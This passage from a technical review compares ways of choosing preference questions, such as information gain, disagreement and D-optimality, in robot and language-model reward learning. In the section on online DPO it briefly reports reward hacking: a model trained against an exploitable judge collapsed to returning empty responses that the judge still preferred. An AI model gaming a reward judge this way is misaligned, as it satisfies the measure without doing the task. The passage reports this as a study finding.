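*Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025) calls information gain standard for preference learning and cites these results as evidence that it learns faster than volume removal and asks easier questions. Volume removal was a weak baseline, though, because its score is highest when the options are identical.

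### Learning to play mini-golf

The next year, Bıyık and colleagues used the Gaussian process reward model described earlier to compare choosing questions by information gain with choosing them at random. In simulated driving and tossing tasks, they drew five random reward functions containing squares and products of the features. The model learned these clearly faster with information gain than with random selection.

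The size of this advantage depended on the test set. Most trajectories made from random actions are dull, with the car shuffling back and forth or the robot missing the object. The researchers therefore tested the reward on a small set of trajectories that all differed by some minimum amount. They warn that random questions could look as good as information gain, or better, on a much larger test set, where dull trajectories would dominate. Random questions mostly compare dull trajectories, so a reward learned from them would suit such a test.

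In a user study, ten people also taught a Fetch robot a version of mini-golf. Each person privately scored eight targets from 2 to 9. The robot could vary only the speed and angle of its shot and didn't know where the targets were. It asked 50 questions in shuffled order, with 15 from each of three methods and five random ones that served as a test. It then played the highest-scoring shot under each learned reward, and the person rated each shot from 1 to 9.

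| Reward model | Questions | Test answers predicted correctly | Rating of the final shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | Information gain | 74% ± 4 | 6.9 ± 0.6 |
| Gaussian process | Random | 62% ± 6 | 5.1 ± 0.7 |
| Weighted sum of speed and angle | Information gain | 62% ± 7 | 3.4 ± 0.7 |

The ranges are standard errors. With the Gaussian process, information gain did significantly better than random questions on both measures (p < 0.05). This is the clearest evidence from real people that the criterion can save labels, but the sample is small. Ten people answered five test questions each, so the difference in accuracy amounts to about six of 50 answers.

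In the bottom row, the reward model is a weighted sum of speed and angle. It can favour only extreme shots, so it can't represent a preference for a target in the middle. Even with well-chosen questions, the final shots were rated lower than those learned from random questions with a better model.

### When ensemble disagreement does as well

Neural networks can represent more complicated rewards, but their posteriors are harder to approximate. Shin and colleagues compared information gain with ensemble disagreement, the vote variance discussed earlier, on D4RL, a public collection of recorded robot and control data. Their system learned a reward from comparisons of short clips, then used it to train a policy from the recordings alone.

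The researchers first checked whether the reward mattered, and often it did not. On one dataset of a hopping robot, a policy trained with the true reward scored 1,152, and one trained with the same reward at every step scored 1,193. If the recordings already show good behaviour, a policy can learn by copying it. The researchers therefore concentrated on five tasks where an uninformative reward substantially hurt performance.

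The table gives the final policy's score on those tasks when an ensemble of seven networks represented the posterior. A score of 100 matches a policy trained with the true reward, and 0 matches random behaviour.

| Task | Random questions | Disagreement | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 78 | 94 | 89 |
| Medium maze | 72 | 86 | 71 |
| Running robot | 96 | 114 | 101 |
| Merging traffic | 110 | 89 | 92 |
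| Kitchen tasks | 80 | 105 | 159 |

Disagreement did best on three tasks, information gain on one and random selection on one. Information gain's result of 159 on the kitchen task is uncertain because each figure averages only three runs. When the researchers used an average that gives most weight to the middle run, information gain fell to 103 on that task and disagreement rose to 139. Disagreement beat information gain on all four tasks for which they report this average, though by about a point or less on the small maze and running robot tasks.

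The choice of policy-training algorithm mattered even more. With a different algorithm, information gain scored 100 in the small maze and 115 in the medium one, while disagreement scored 55 and 33. A policy's score is therefore weak evidence of which criterion learned the better reward.

The accuracy of the learned reward on unseen comparisons is a more direct measure. Shin and colleagues report it for the five tasks and a hopping robot. After five rounds of questions, the average accuracy across the six was 83 per cent for random selection, 85 for disagreement and 84 for information gain. After ten rounds, it was 86, 91 and 91. By then, both active criteria were clearly better than random selection and performed almost equally. Their similarity is unsurprising because the simulated users never made mistakes.

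The advantage disappeared when six people supplied the answers. Each compared 100 random pairs of clips from the medium maze, and each method then chose 15 of those answers to learn from. Policies trained on one person's answers scored an average of 120 with random selection and 117 with either active criterion, compared with the 135 that the true reward would have given. The researchers think 100 pairs were too few to choose from. When they pooled all 600 answers, disagreement and random selection both scored 123, but information gain fell to 104.

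### Tracking uncertainty in a small subspace

Zhou and Biyik offer the most thorough test of information gain with neural reward models. To find the 200 directions that their Kalman filter tracks, they first train a small network on eight labelled comparisons and record its parameters at 200 points during training. The directions they extract from these records form the columns of a matrix $U$. The network's parameters are then

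$$w = w_* + Uz,$$

where $w_*$ is the network at the end of this training. The Gaussian posterior over the 200 numbers in $z$ has mean $m$ and covariance $\Sigma$.

Let $\hat p$ be the predicted probability that the person picks the first option, and let $y$ be 1 if they do and 0 if they don't. The Kalman filter approximates $\hat p$ by a straight line near the current mean. With $\beta$ absorbed into the reward gap $g$, the slope is $J = \hat p(1-\hat p)\nabla_z g$, and the update is

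$$K = \frac{\Sigma J}{J^{\top}\Sigma J + v}, \qquad m \leftarrow m + K(y-\hat p), \qquad \Sigma \leftarrow \Sigma - KJ^{\top}\Sigma.$$

The vector $K$ determines how much the beliefs change. It is large when uncertainty about the pair is high and the predicted choice is close. The method repeats the straight-line approximation five times per answer, which improved its predictions. It chooses the next question by computing the information gain from 100 sampled networks.

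The update treats the noise in every answer as Gaussian with the same variance, $v = 0.07$, but the score uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which the variance depends on the pair. Performance was sensitive to $v$ and the other noise settings. When $v$ was too small and the prior was too wide, the predictions improved for a few questions and then got steadily worse. A new task might therefore need extra labelled comparisons to tune these settings.

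### The criterion and the posterior

Zhou and Biyik tested the method on 12 D4RL datasets covering running and hopping robots, a robot hand twirling a pen, and mazes. Each system asked 60 questions from a pool of 150,000 pairs, and they repeated every experiment 12 times. The simulated users followed the Bradley–Terry model with $\beta = 7$, so 5 to 15 per cent of their answers were mistakes. (One appendix describes the answers as error-free, but the main text and the listed settings describe noisy ones.)

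Zhou and Biyik compared the Kalman filter with four other ways of representing the posterior, and ran each with random questions and with questions chosen by information gain. They measured the log-likelihood of held-out answers, averaged over the course of learning. The table puts the ten combinations on one scale, calculated from the differences they report. An ensemble with random questions scores zero, and higher is better.

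| Posterior | Random questions | Information gain | Effect of the criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five networks | 0 | 0.12 | +0.12 (p < 0.001) |
| Dropout | −0.06 | −0.08 | −0.02 (p = 0.83) |
| Laplace approximation | −0.08 | −0.04 | +0.04 (p = 0.01) |
| Sampling the last layer | 0.13 | 0.16 | +0.03 (p < 0.001) |
| Kalman filter in a subspace | 0.16 | 0.17 | +0.01 (p = 0.08) |

Choosing an ensemble's questions by information gain instead of at random improved the score by 0.12. Keeping the random questions but replacing the ensemble with the Kalman filter improved it by 0.16. Making both changes improved it by 0.17, so information gain added only 0.01 to the Kalman filter's score. Zhou and Biyik conclude that information gain did not significantly improve their own method, although it helped three of the other four methods.

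The comparison somewhat overstates how much a better posterior helps learning. The Kalman filter often predicted answers much better than the other methods before any of the 60 questions, probably because it was less overfitted to the first eight labels, and its average includes this early advantage. The number of samples doesn't explain the result, because the filter still did best when every method used five samples.

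When Zhou and Biyik replaced information gain with disagreement or answer entropy, the two best posteriors did no better than they did with random questions. Across all five methods, information gain worked best, followed by disagreement and then entropy. The Kalman filter did very badly on one pen dataset and one large-maze dataset with questions chosen by disagreement.

Together with the earlier studies, this fits the idea that information gain helps most when answers are noisy. It roughly tied with disagreement when simulated users made no mistakes, and did better when they made mistakes 5 to 15 per cent of the time. But the studies also differed in their networks, datasets and numbers of questions, so noise may not be the reason.

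### From better rewards to better behaviour

More accurate rewards did not lead to better policies. Zhou and Biyik trained policies with the rewards from every method, and all performed about equally well, matching or falling slightly short of a policy trained with the true reward. Perhaps even the less accurate rewards were good enough. The reward may also have had little effect on policy performance in some of the datasets, as Shin and colleagues found for several in the same collection.

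The method also worked with camera images. V-D4RL contains image versions of some D4RL tasks, and Zhou and Biyik used a pretrained network to summarise each clip as 512 numbers. The Kalman filter then tracked 500 directions in the parameters of the layers that turn this summary into a reward. Across three tasks with five runs each, the filter did about as well as an ensemble and better than dropout. Choosing questions by information gain worked better overall than choosing them at random, though not consistently from task to task. The system needed 150 labelled comparisons before it could choose its own questions, compared with eight in the tests without images, which limits how many labels good choices could save.

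Another test used recordings of real robot arms moving objects such as blocks and a toy mushroom. The Kalman filter and last-layer sampling again learned best. Each label ranked a successful attempt above a failed one, so the test covered real movements but not human preferences.

### How far the results carry over to people

The simulated users in the 2019 experiments answered according to the same choice model, with the same $\beta$, that the system used to select questions and interpret the answers, so these experiments show how well information gain works when its assumptions are true. Real people get tired, overlook features and change their minds. Zhou and Biyik found no benefit from active questions when they used crowd-sourced labels.

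The rewards were also simple. The robot rewards in the 2019 study had at most a handful of weights, few enough for accurate posterior sampling, and the mini-golf reward depended on two features. Gaussian processes become computationally demanding as the number of features grows. Zhou and Biyik's standard networks had only two hidden layers of 64 units, and they say it is unclear whether their method would work for reward models built on large pretrained networks.

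The studies with people were small, and most participants worked from instructions or from scores they had fixed beforehand. Recent studies are similar. In *CRED*, people answered six questions per task, and the instructions were written to define a true reward, for example by explaining that crossing grass might use more energy. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, participants saw three trajectories chosen under the true reward before answering ten questions for each of two tasks. Giving people a known reward lets researchers measure accuracy, but it probably makes their answers more consistent than answers based on their own preferences. Six to fifteen questions are also too few to show what happens late in learning, when choosing questions by information gain tends to produce harder ones.

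People may also lose patience before then. *Improving through Interaction* (2026) points out that as the robot's estimate becomes accurate, maximising information gain can lead it to show trajectories with rewards close to zero, because it looks for options that its estimate rates equally. The user then sees no improvement in the robot's behaviour, even though it is learning. Simulated users never give up for that reason, so experiments with them can't show how many real people would.

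## Does it save labels when training reward models for language models?

In experiments on language models, savings have ranged from none to five sixths of the labels. Most of these experiments tested rules related to expected information gain rather than the criterion itself, so what each result shows depends on which rule was used.

The reward model in these experiments usually starts as a language model pretrained on a large amount of text. Developers replace its last layer, which predicted the next word, with one that outputs a reward, and then fit the model to comparisons of responses. Pretraining greatly reduces the number of labels needed, but learning to summarise documents can still take up to 100,000 comparisons. At five minutes each, that is more than four years of full-time work, according to *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022).

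### The first null result

Gleave and Irving used human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. They trained an ensemble of networks, each starting as a copy of the same 417-million-parameter pretrained model with a new random last layer. Each network was trained on a different random half of the data. The system chose 4,096 comparisons to learn from, selecting each by drawing 16 at random from the dataset and keeping the one with the highest score.

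In a test over five runs, none of three rules for choosing pairs led to significantly faster learning than random selection. Uncertainty sampling picks the pair whose predicted answer is closest to 50–50. Thompson sampling picks a network at random and follows its predictions. The third rule picks the pair on which the networks' predicted probabilities have the largest variance.

The variance rule ranks pairs much as expected information gain does when predicted probabilities are near 50 per cent. Most predictions were probably in that range, because models of this size had well-calibrated probabilities and agreed with the human labels only 62 per cent of the time, even after training on the whole dataset.

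To find out what went wrong, Gleave and Irving trained a reward model on all the human labels and treated its predicted probabilities as the truth. They then trained ensembles on answers drawn from those probabilities, which let them measure each ensemble's error on every pair. The rank correlation between the ensemble's variance and its error was 0.25 with three networks and 0.36 with 42.

A correlation that weak loses most of the possible benefit of choosing pairs. If the errors and variances are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.36 means that the highest-variance pair out of 16 has an error about 0.7 standard deviations above average, compared with 1.8 for a pair chosen using a perfect estimate.

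Gleave and Irving suspect that the networks were too similar because they all started from the same pretrained model. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) supports this, reporting that reward models have limited diversity when their base models share pretraining data. Gleave and Irving conjecture that staying close to the pretrained model saves labels but makes the ensemble a poor measure of epistemic uncertainty.

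The experiment could also have missed a moderate benefit. The 95 per cent interval for the 62 per cent accuracy was plus or minus 3 points, and the fully trained model scored only 12 points above guessing. An active rule that improved accuracy by a point or two might have saved many labels without the difference showing.

### Adding variety among the prompts

BAL-PM, a 2024 method, addresses two suspected causes of such failures. The first is that approximate posteriors for large language models are biased, which makes information scores computed from them unreliable. The second is that developers collect labels in large batches, where the highest-scoring pairs tend to be redundant, and scoring a batch jointly takes too much computation at this scale.

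BAL-PM therefore adds a second term to the information gain:

$$\text{score}(Q) = I(w;y \mid Q) + \lambda\,H(\text{prompts already chosen, plus the prompt in } Q).$$

The entropy in the second term measures how widely the chosen prompts are spread in the language model's feature space, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. With two equally distinct topics, ten prompts about one have an entropy of zero, while five about each have an entropy of 1 bit. Once the batch contains several prompts about one topic, a prompt about the other can be chosen even if its information gain is lower. The entropy term doesn't depend on the reward model, so it still works when the uncertainty estimates are bad.

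BAL-PM estimates information gain using an ensemble of adapters, small trainable networks attached to a language model whose own parameters stay fixed. On two datasets labelled by people, it needed 33 and 68 per cent fewer labels than random selection. However, its combined score also favours covering the prompts evenly, which might account for much of the savings.

### Eight rules compared

Shen and colleagues ran a broader comparison of eight rules, using three open language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters and two sets of prompts from the AI company Anthropic, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. The language models turned each prompt and response into a fixed list of numbers, and a small network learned the reward from those numbers. A separate, already trained reward model supplied the labels.

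In each round, the system drew 500 prompts with ten responses each, giving 22,500 possible pairs of responses to the same prompt. Each rule selected between 125 and 1,000 pairs from a random 20,000 of these. The researchers then measured how well the learned reward ranked 500 new responses to each test prompt, and how good its top-ranked response was.

D-optimality, applied to the network's last layer, performed best overall and varied least between runs. A version that also counted the information from earlier rounds did about as well. The other rules, including BatchBALD, entropy sampling and choosing the largest predicted gap, were less stable.

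D-optimality's advantage over BatchBALD is surprising because BatchBALD estimates the joint information directly, while D-optimality only approximates it. Shen and colleagues suggest that treating the earlier layers as known makes D-optimality more robust than a fully Bayesian method. Batch size may also have mattered, because the answers to 125 comparisons could carry far more than about 10 bits, the most BatchBALD can estimate with 1,000 posterior samples. D-optimality uses a determinant, which doesn't have this limit.

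Shen and colleagues also let the system compare responses to different prompts, such as an answer about cooking and one about tax. This improved the reward model under every selection rule for the same number of labels, and entropy sampling improved the most. A likely reason is that two responses to one prompt with nearly equal rewards are often similar, so a label comparing them provides little information. Two equally good responses to different prompts can differ in many features, which adds variety that entropy sampling doesn't select for by itself.

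The experiment doesn't show whether people could answer such questions. The reward model that supplied the labels scores every response on the same scale, so it can compare a recipe with tax advice as easily as it can compare two recipes. A person might find the first comparison meaningless, and the extra noise in their labels could cancel the benefit.

### Guarantees that depend on the problem

Zhao and Jun analyse how many labels a system needs to predict the preferred response correctly for every pair in a dataset. Besides their simple rule that favours near-ties, they designed an algorithm whose label count depends on the dataset's difficulty. Earlier guarantees for active preference learning covered only the worst case.

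Let $\Delta_i$ be the feature difference for pair $i$, let $\lambda_i$ be the share of questions spent on it, and let $H(\lambda) = \sum_i \lambda_i p_i(1-p_i)\Delta_i\Delta_i^{\top}$ be the average Fisher information per question. The difficulty of the dataset is

$$\rho^* = \min_{\lambda}\,\max_i\,\frac{\Delta_i^{\top}H(\lambda)^{-1}\Delta_i}{(w\cdot\Delta_i)^2}.$$

The numerator measures the uncertainty about a pair's log-odds, and the denominator measures how far the pair is from a tie. The best allocation minimizes the largest of these ratios. If each pair tests a separate weight, $\rho^*$ is the sum of $1/(p_i(1-p_i)g_i^2)$ over the pairs, where $g_i$ is the log-odds of pair $i$. Each pair should then get questions in proportion to its term. For three pairs with log-odds of 2, 1 and 0.2, the terms are about 2.4, 5.1 and 101, so the near-tie gets 93 per cent of the questions.

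This allocation depends on $w$, so the algorithm can't calculate it in advance and works in rounds instead. In each round, it estimates $w$, drops the pairs whose preferred response is already clear, and calculates a new allocation for the rest. At the end, it asks all the questions from these rounds again and fits the final reward to the new answers, because the guarantee requires questions chosen without using the answers in the fit. The main term in its label count is proportional to $\rho^*$, up to logarithmic factors, and further terms account for a warm-up phase and for keeping the estimates reliable.

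Zhao and Jun also prove a lower limit. Any method that gets every pair right with probability at least $1-\delta$ on every such problem needs, on average, at least

$$8\,S(B)\big(1-S(B)\big)\,\rho^*\,\ln\frac{1}{2.4\,\delta}$$

labels, where $S$ is the logistic function and $B$ is the largest log-odds of any pair in absolute value. The factor in front of $\rho^*$ is 1.6 for $B = 1$, 0.36 for $B = 3$ and 0.05 for $B = 5$. The algorithm's main term is therefore close to the best possible when no preference is very strong, but the proof leaves more room for improvement when some are.

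The theory assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, that no pair is an exact tie, and that asking about a pair again yields a fresh answer. In a stored dataset, each pair usually has one fixed label, so the system can't average out the noise in a near-tie by asking about it repeatedly.

Zhao and Jun tested their simpler near-tie rule on Anthropic's human-labelled comparisons. They kept a language model with about 2 billion parameters fixed, trained only a linear layer on its features, and selected 50 pairs at a time. On average over 50 runs, models trained on pairs chosen by the near-tie rule predicted held-out labels better than those trained on pairs chosen by random selection, D-optimality, uncertainty sampling or two other rules. They also picked better responses from sets of eight, according to two reward models, although the advantage over D-optimality was small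 and some of the intervals included zero.

D-optimality did well early but then improved slowly, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and caught up. Zhao and Jun attribute this to D-optimality not using the labels it collects, although their formula for it includes the current estimate of $w$. The pattern would also arise if the system first had to learn the main weights and later had mostly near-ties left to settle.

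The opposite problem appeared in their simulated data, where uncertainty sampling did much worse than every other rule. Of 100 pairs, 40 were near-ties that all tested the same direction in feature space. Uncertainty sampling kept choosing those, which left many of the easy pairs unsettled.

### When the aim is to train the language model

Some developers skip the separate reward model and use Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which adjusts a language model to make preferred responses more likely and rejected ones less likely, relative to a fixed starting model. In its online form, the current model writes new responses, a judge compares some of them, and training continues on the results.

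*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested active selection in this setting. Its rule first keeps the prompts for which the language model's responses have the highest entropy, then picks the response pairs with the largest difference in the reward implied by the model. This entropy measures how varied the model's responses are, not how uncertain a judge's preference is, and the second step favours comparisons whose outcomes are the most predictable. Neither step uses expected information gain, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about that criterion.

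The table shows results for harmlessness training. Each entry gives the percentage of cases in which the judge preferred the trained model's response to the starting model's, first for training with random pairs and then for training with actively chosen ones. The same judge provided the training labels, and each figure averages three runs.

| Judge | Llama 3.2 (3B) | Qwen3 (1.7B) | Gemma (2B) |
|---|---|---|---|
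| DeBERTa, a weak reward model | 74 / 97 | 98 / 97 | 79 / 97 |
| Beaver, a safety reward model | 86 / 88 | 60 / 61 | 55 / 76 |
| Skywork, a strong reward model | 77 / 73 | 61 / 62 | 74 / 73 |
| GPT-5-mini | 86 / 79 | 85 / 66 | 69 / 65 |

Random and active selection each did better in six of the twelve cases. Active selection had its largest advantages with the two judges that were easiest to exploit, where some runs with random pairs collapsed. With Gemma and Beaver, random selection reduced accuracy on general benchmarks by an average of almost 10 points, while active selection left it unchanged. Such a collapse may not show up in the judge's preferences. In one example with Gemma and Beaver, the model eventually returned only empty responses, and the judge still preferred them more than 70 per cent of the time.

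With GPT-5-mini as the judge, random selection had the higher win rate for all three models. Oh and colleagues conclude that active selection may make fragile training more stable but doesn't save labels.

Each cycle of choosing pairs and updating the model took 181 seconds with active selection and 9 seconds with random pairs. The extra 172 seconds matter when a model supplies labels almost instantly. If a person spends five minutes on each comparison, saving one label per cycle would more than make up for them.

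In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) report the opposite result for a rule that also favours large gaps. Responses to each prompt could come from 30 open language models from 12 families. An ensemble of small networks on fixed features estimated each response's reward and the uncertainty of that estimate. The system then chose one pair of responses per prompt for a large language model to judge. With a sixth of the annotated data, language models trained on the resulting datasets performed as well as or better than those trained on datasets built by fixed rules.

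The two best rules chose pairs in which one response might be much better than the other. One draws a plausible reward for every response and pairs the highest with the lowest, and the other picks the pair with the largest gap under optimistic assumptions. Both did better than InfoMax, the tested rule closest to information gain. InfoMax chooses the pair whose preference probability has the widest confidence interval.

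However, InfoMax can differ a lot from information gain because it adds the two responses' separate uncertainties. Suppose the reward estimates leave it unclear whether all responses to a prompt are good or bad, but make it fairly clear which of two responses is better. Both rewards then have wide intervals, but the difference between them has a narrow one. Information gain would give that pair a low score, while InfoMax might choose it.

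Large gaps between responses could still help even if they provide little information about the reward. Melikidze and colleagues build on the hypothesis that a language model learns from the contrast between a better and a worse response. Under this hypothesis, a pair with a clear contrast makes a good training example even when its label is easy to predict.

### Testing the explanations

The table compares the studies on the points that might explain their disagreement.

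| Study | Source of labels | What the labels trained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gleave and Irving | People | A whole language model | No significant gain over random |
| BAL-PM | People | Small networks on fixed features | 33 and 68 per cent fewer labels than random |
| Shen and colleagues | Reward model | A small network on fixed features | D-optimality best |
| Zhao and Jun | People | A linear layer on fixed features | Near-tie rule best; D-optimality good early |
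| Oh and colleagues | Reward models and GPT-5 | A language model, through small added weights | No consistent gain over random |
| Melikidze and colleagues | Language model | Small networks for choosing pairs, then language models | Large-gap rules best |

Annotators often agree on only 60 to 75 per cent of comparisons between language model responses. If every pair were equally hard, each annotator would pick the more popular response 72 to 85 per cent of the time, and one answer could carry at most 0.15 to 0.40 bits. But such uniform noise reduces the value of random questions too, so it doesn't explain why choosing questions would fail to help. Both BAL-PM and Zhao and Jun's rule improved on random selection with human labels, and Oh and colleagues found no consistent gain without human labels. Noise matters more when it differs between pairs. Gleave and Irving think it did in their data,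 and that this is why uncertainty sampling picked comparisons with unreliable answers.

Oh and colleagues suggest that modern language models need so little steering that random pairs teach them enough. That can't be the whole explanation, since the studies that kept a pretrained model fixed also relied on strong pretrained features and still benefited from choosing pairs. Judging by the table, the difference may lie in how well the system can estimate its uncertainty. It can do this fairly well when only a small network or one layer is learning, but when the whole language model changes, it has only a few near-identical networks to judge by. This fits the robot experiments, where a better posterior often helped more than a better criterion.

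The pattern comes from a few studies, which also used different rules for choosing comparisons. Fixing the features may also limit how accurate the reward model can become, so label savings measured with fixed features may not carry over to training the whole model.

*RewardUQ* (2026) compares several ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty, including ensembles and Laplace approximations. It checks, for example, how often a model is both confident and right, where "confident" means that the intervals for the two rewards don't overlap. The size of the language model and its starting point mattered most. Most earlier studies started from general-purpose models and could have done better with models already tuned to predict rewards. *RewardUQ* doesn't measure how many labels are saved, but Gleave and Irving's result suggests that the quality of the uncertainty estimates limits that number.

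Shen and colleagues found that D-optimality worked better with smaller batches, while the other rules showed no clear trend. Redundancy within batches may explain why plain BALD does badly when it selects the highest-scoring comparisons from a large pool. It explains Gleave and Irving's result less well, because drawing 16 new comparisons at random for each choice already prevented the system from filling a batch with near-copies.

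Choosing one candidate pair in 16 gives less room for improvement than choosing 500 from 20,000, but the difference is smaller than it looks. If the score were perfect and normally distributed, the chosen pairs would average 1.8 standard deviations above the mean in the first case and 2.3 in the second. Shen and colleagues also found that the number of candidates had little effect on their results.

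How much the candidate responses differ may matter more. Oh and colleagues used one language model to write all the responses, so even the largest predicted gap might have been small or mistaken. Melikidze and colleagues had 30 models of very different ability to choose from. This could explain why looking for large gaps helped in one study but not the other, though the rules and training methods also differed.

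Both human labels and labels from models have produced gains in some studies and null results in others. However, the size of a saving with human labels is hard to predict from the saving with model labels, because a reward model applies one fixed scale to every response, whereas human labels usually come from many people with different standards. In Zhou and Biyik's control tasks, the benefit of choosing questions disappeared with crowd-sourced labels.

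The human labels in the language model studies came from existing datasets, so the system could choose which labels to reveal but couldn't write a new pair to resolve a particular uncertainty or ask the same person a follow-up question. Gleave and Irving warn that using existing datasets may underestimate the benefit of active learning, because newly written pairs could be more informative than any in the dataset. These studies also don't test whether annotators would answer less reliably if they saw only the selected comparisons, which may be harder.
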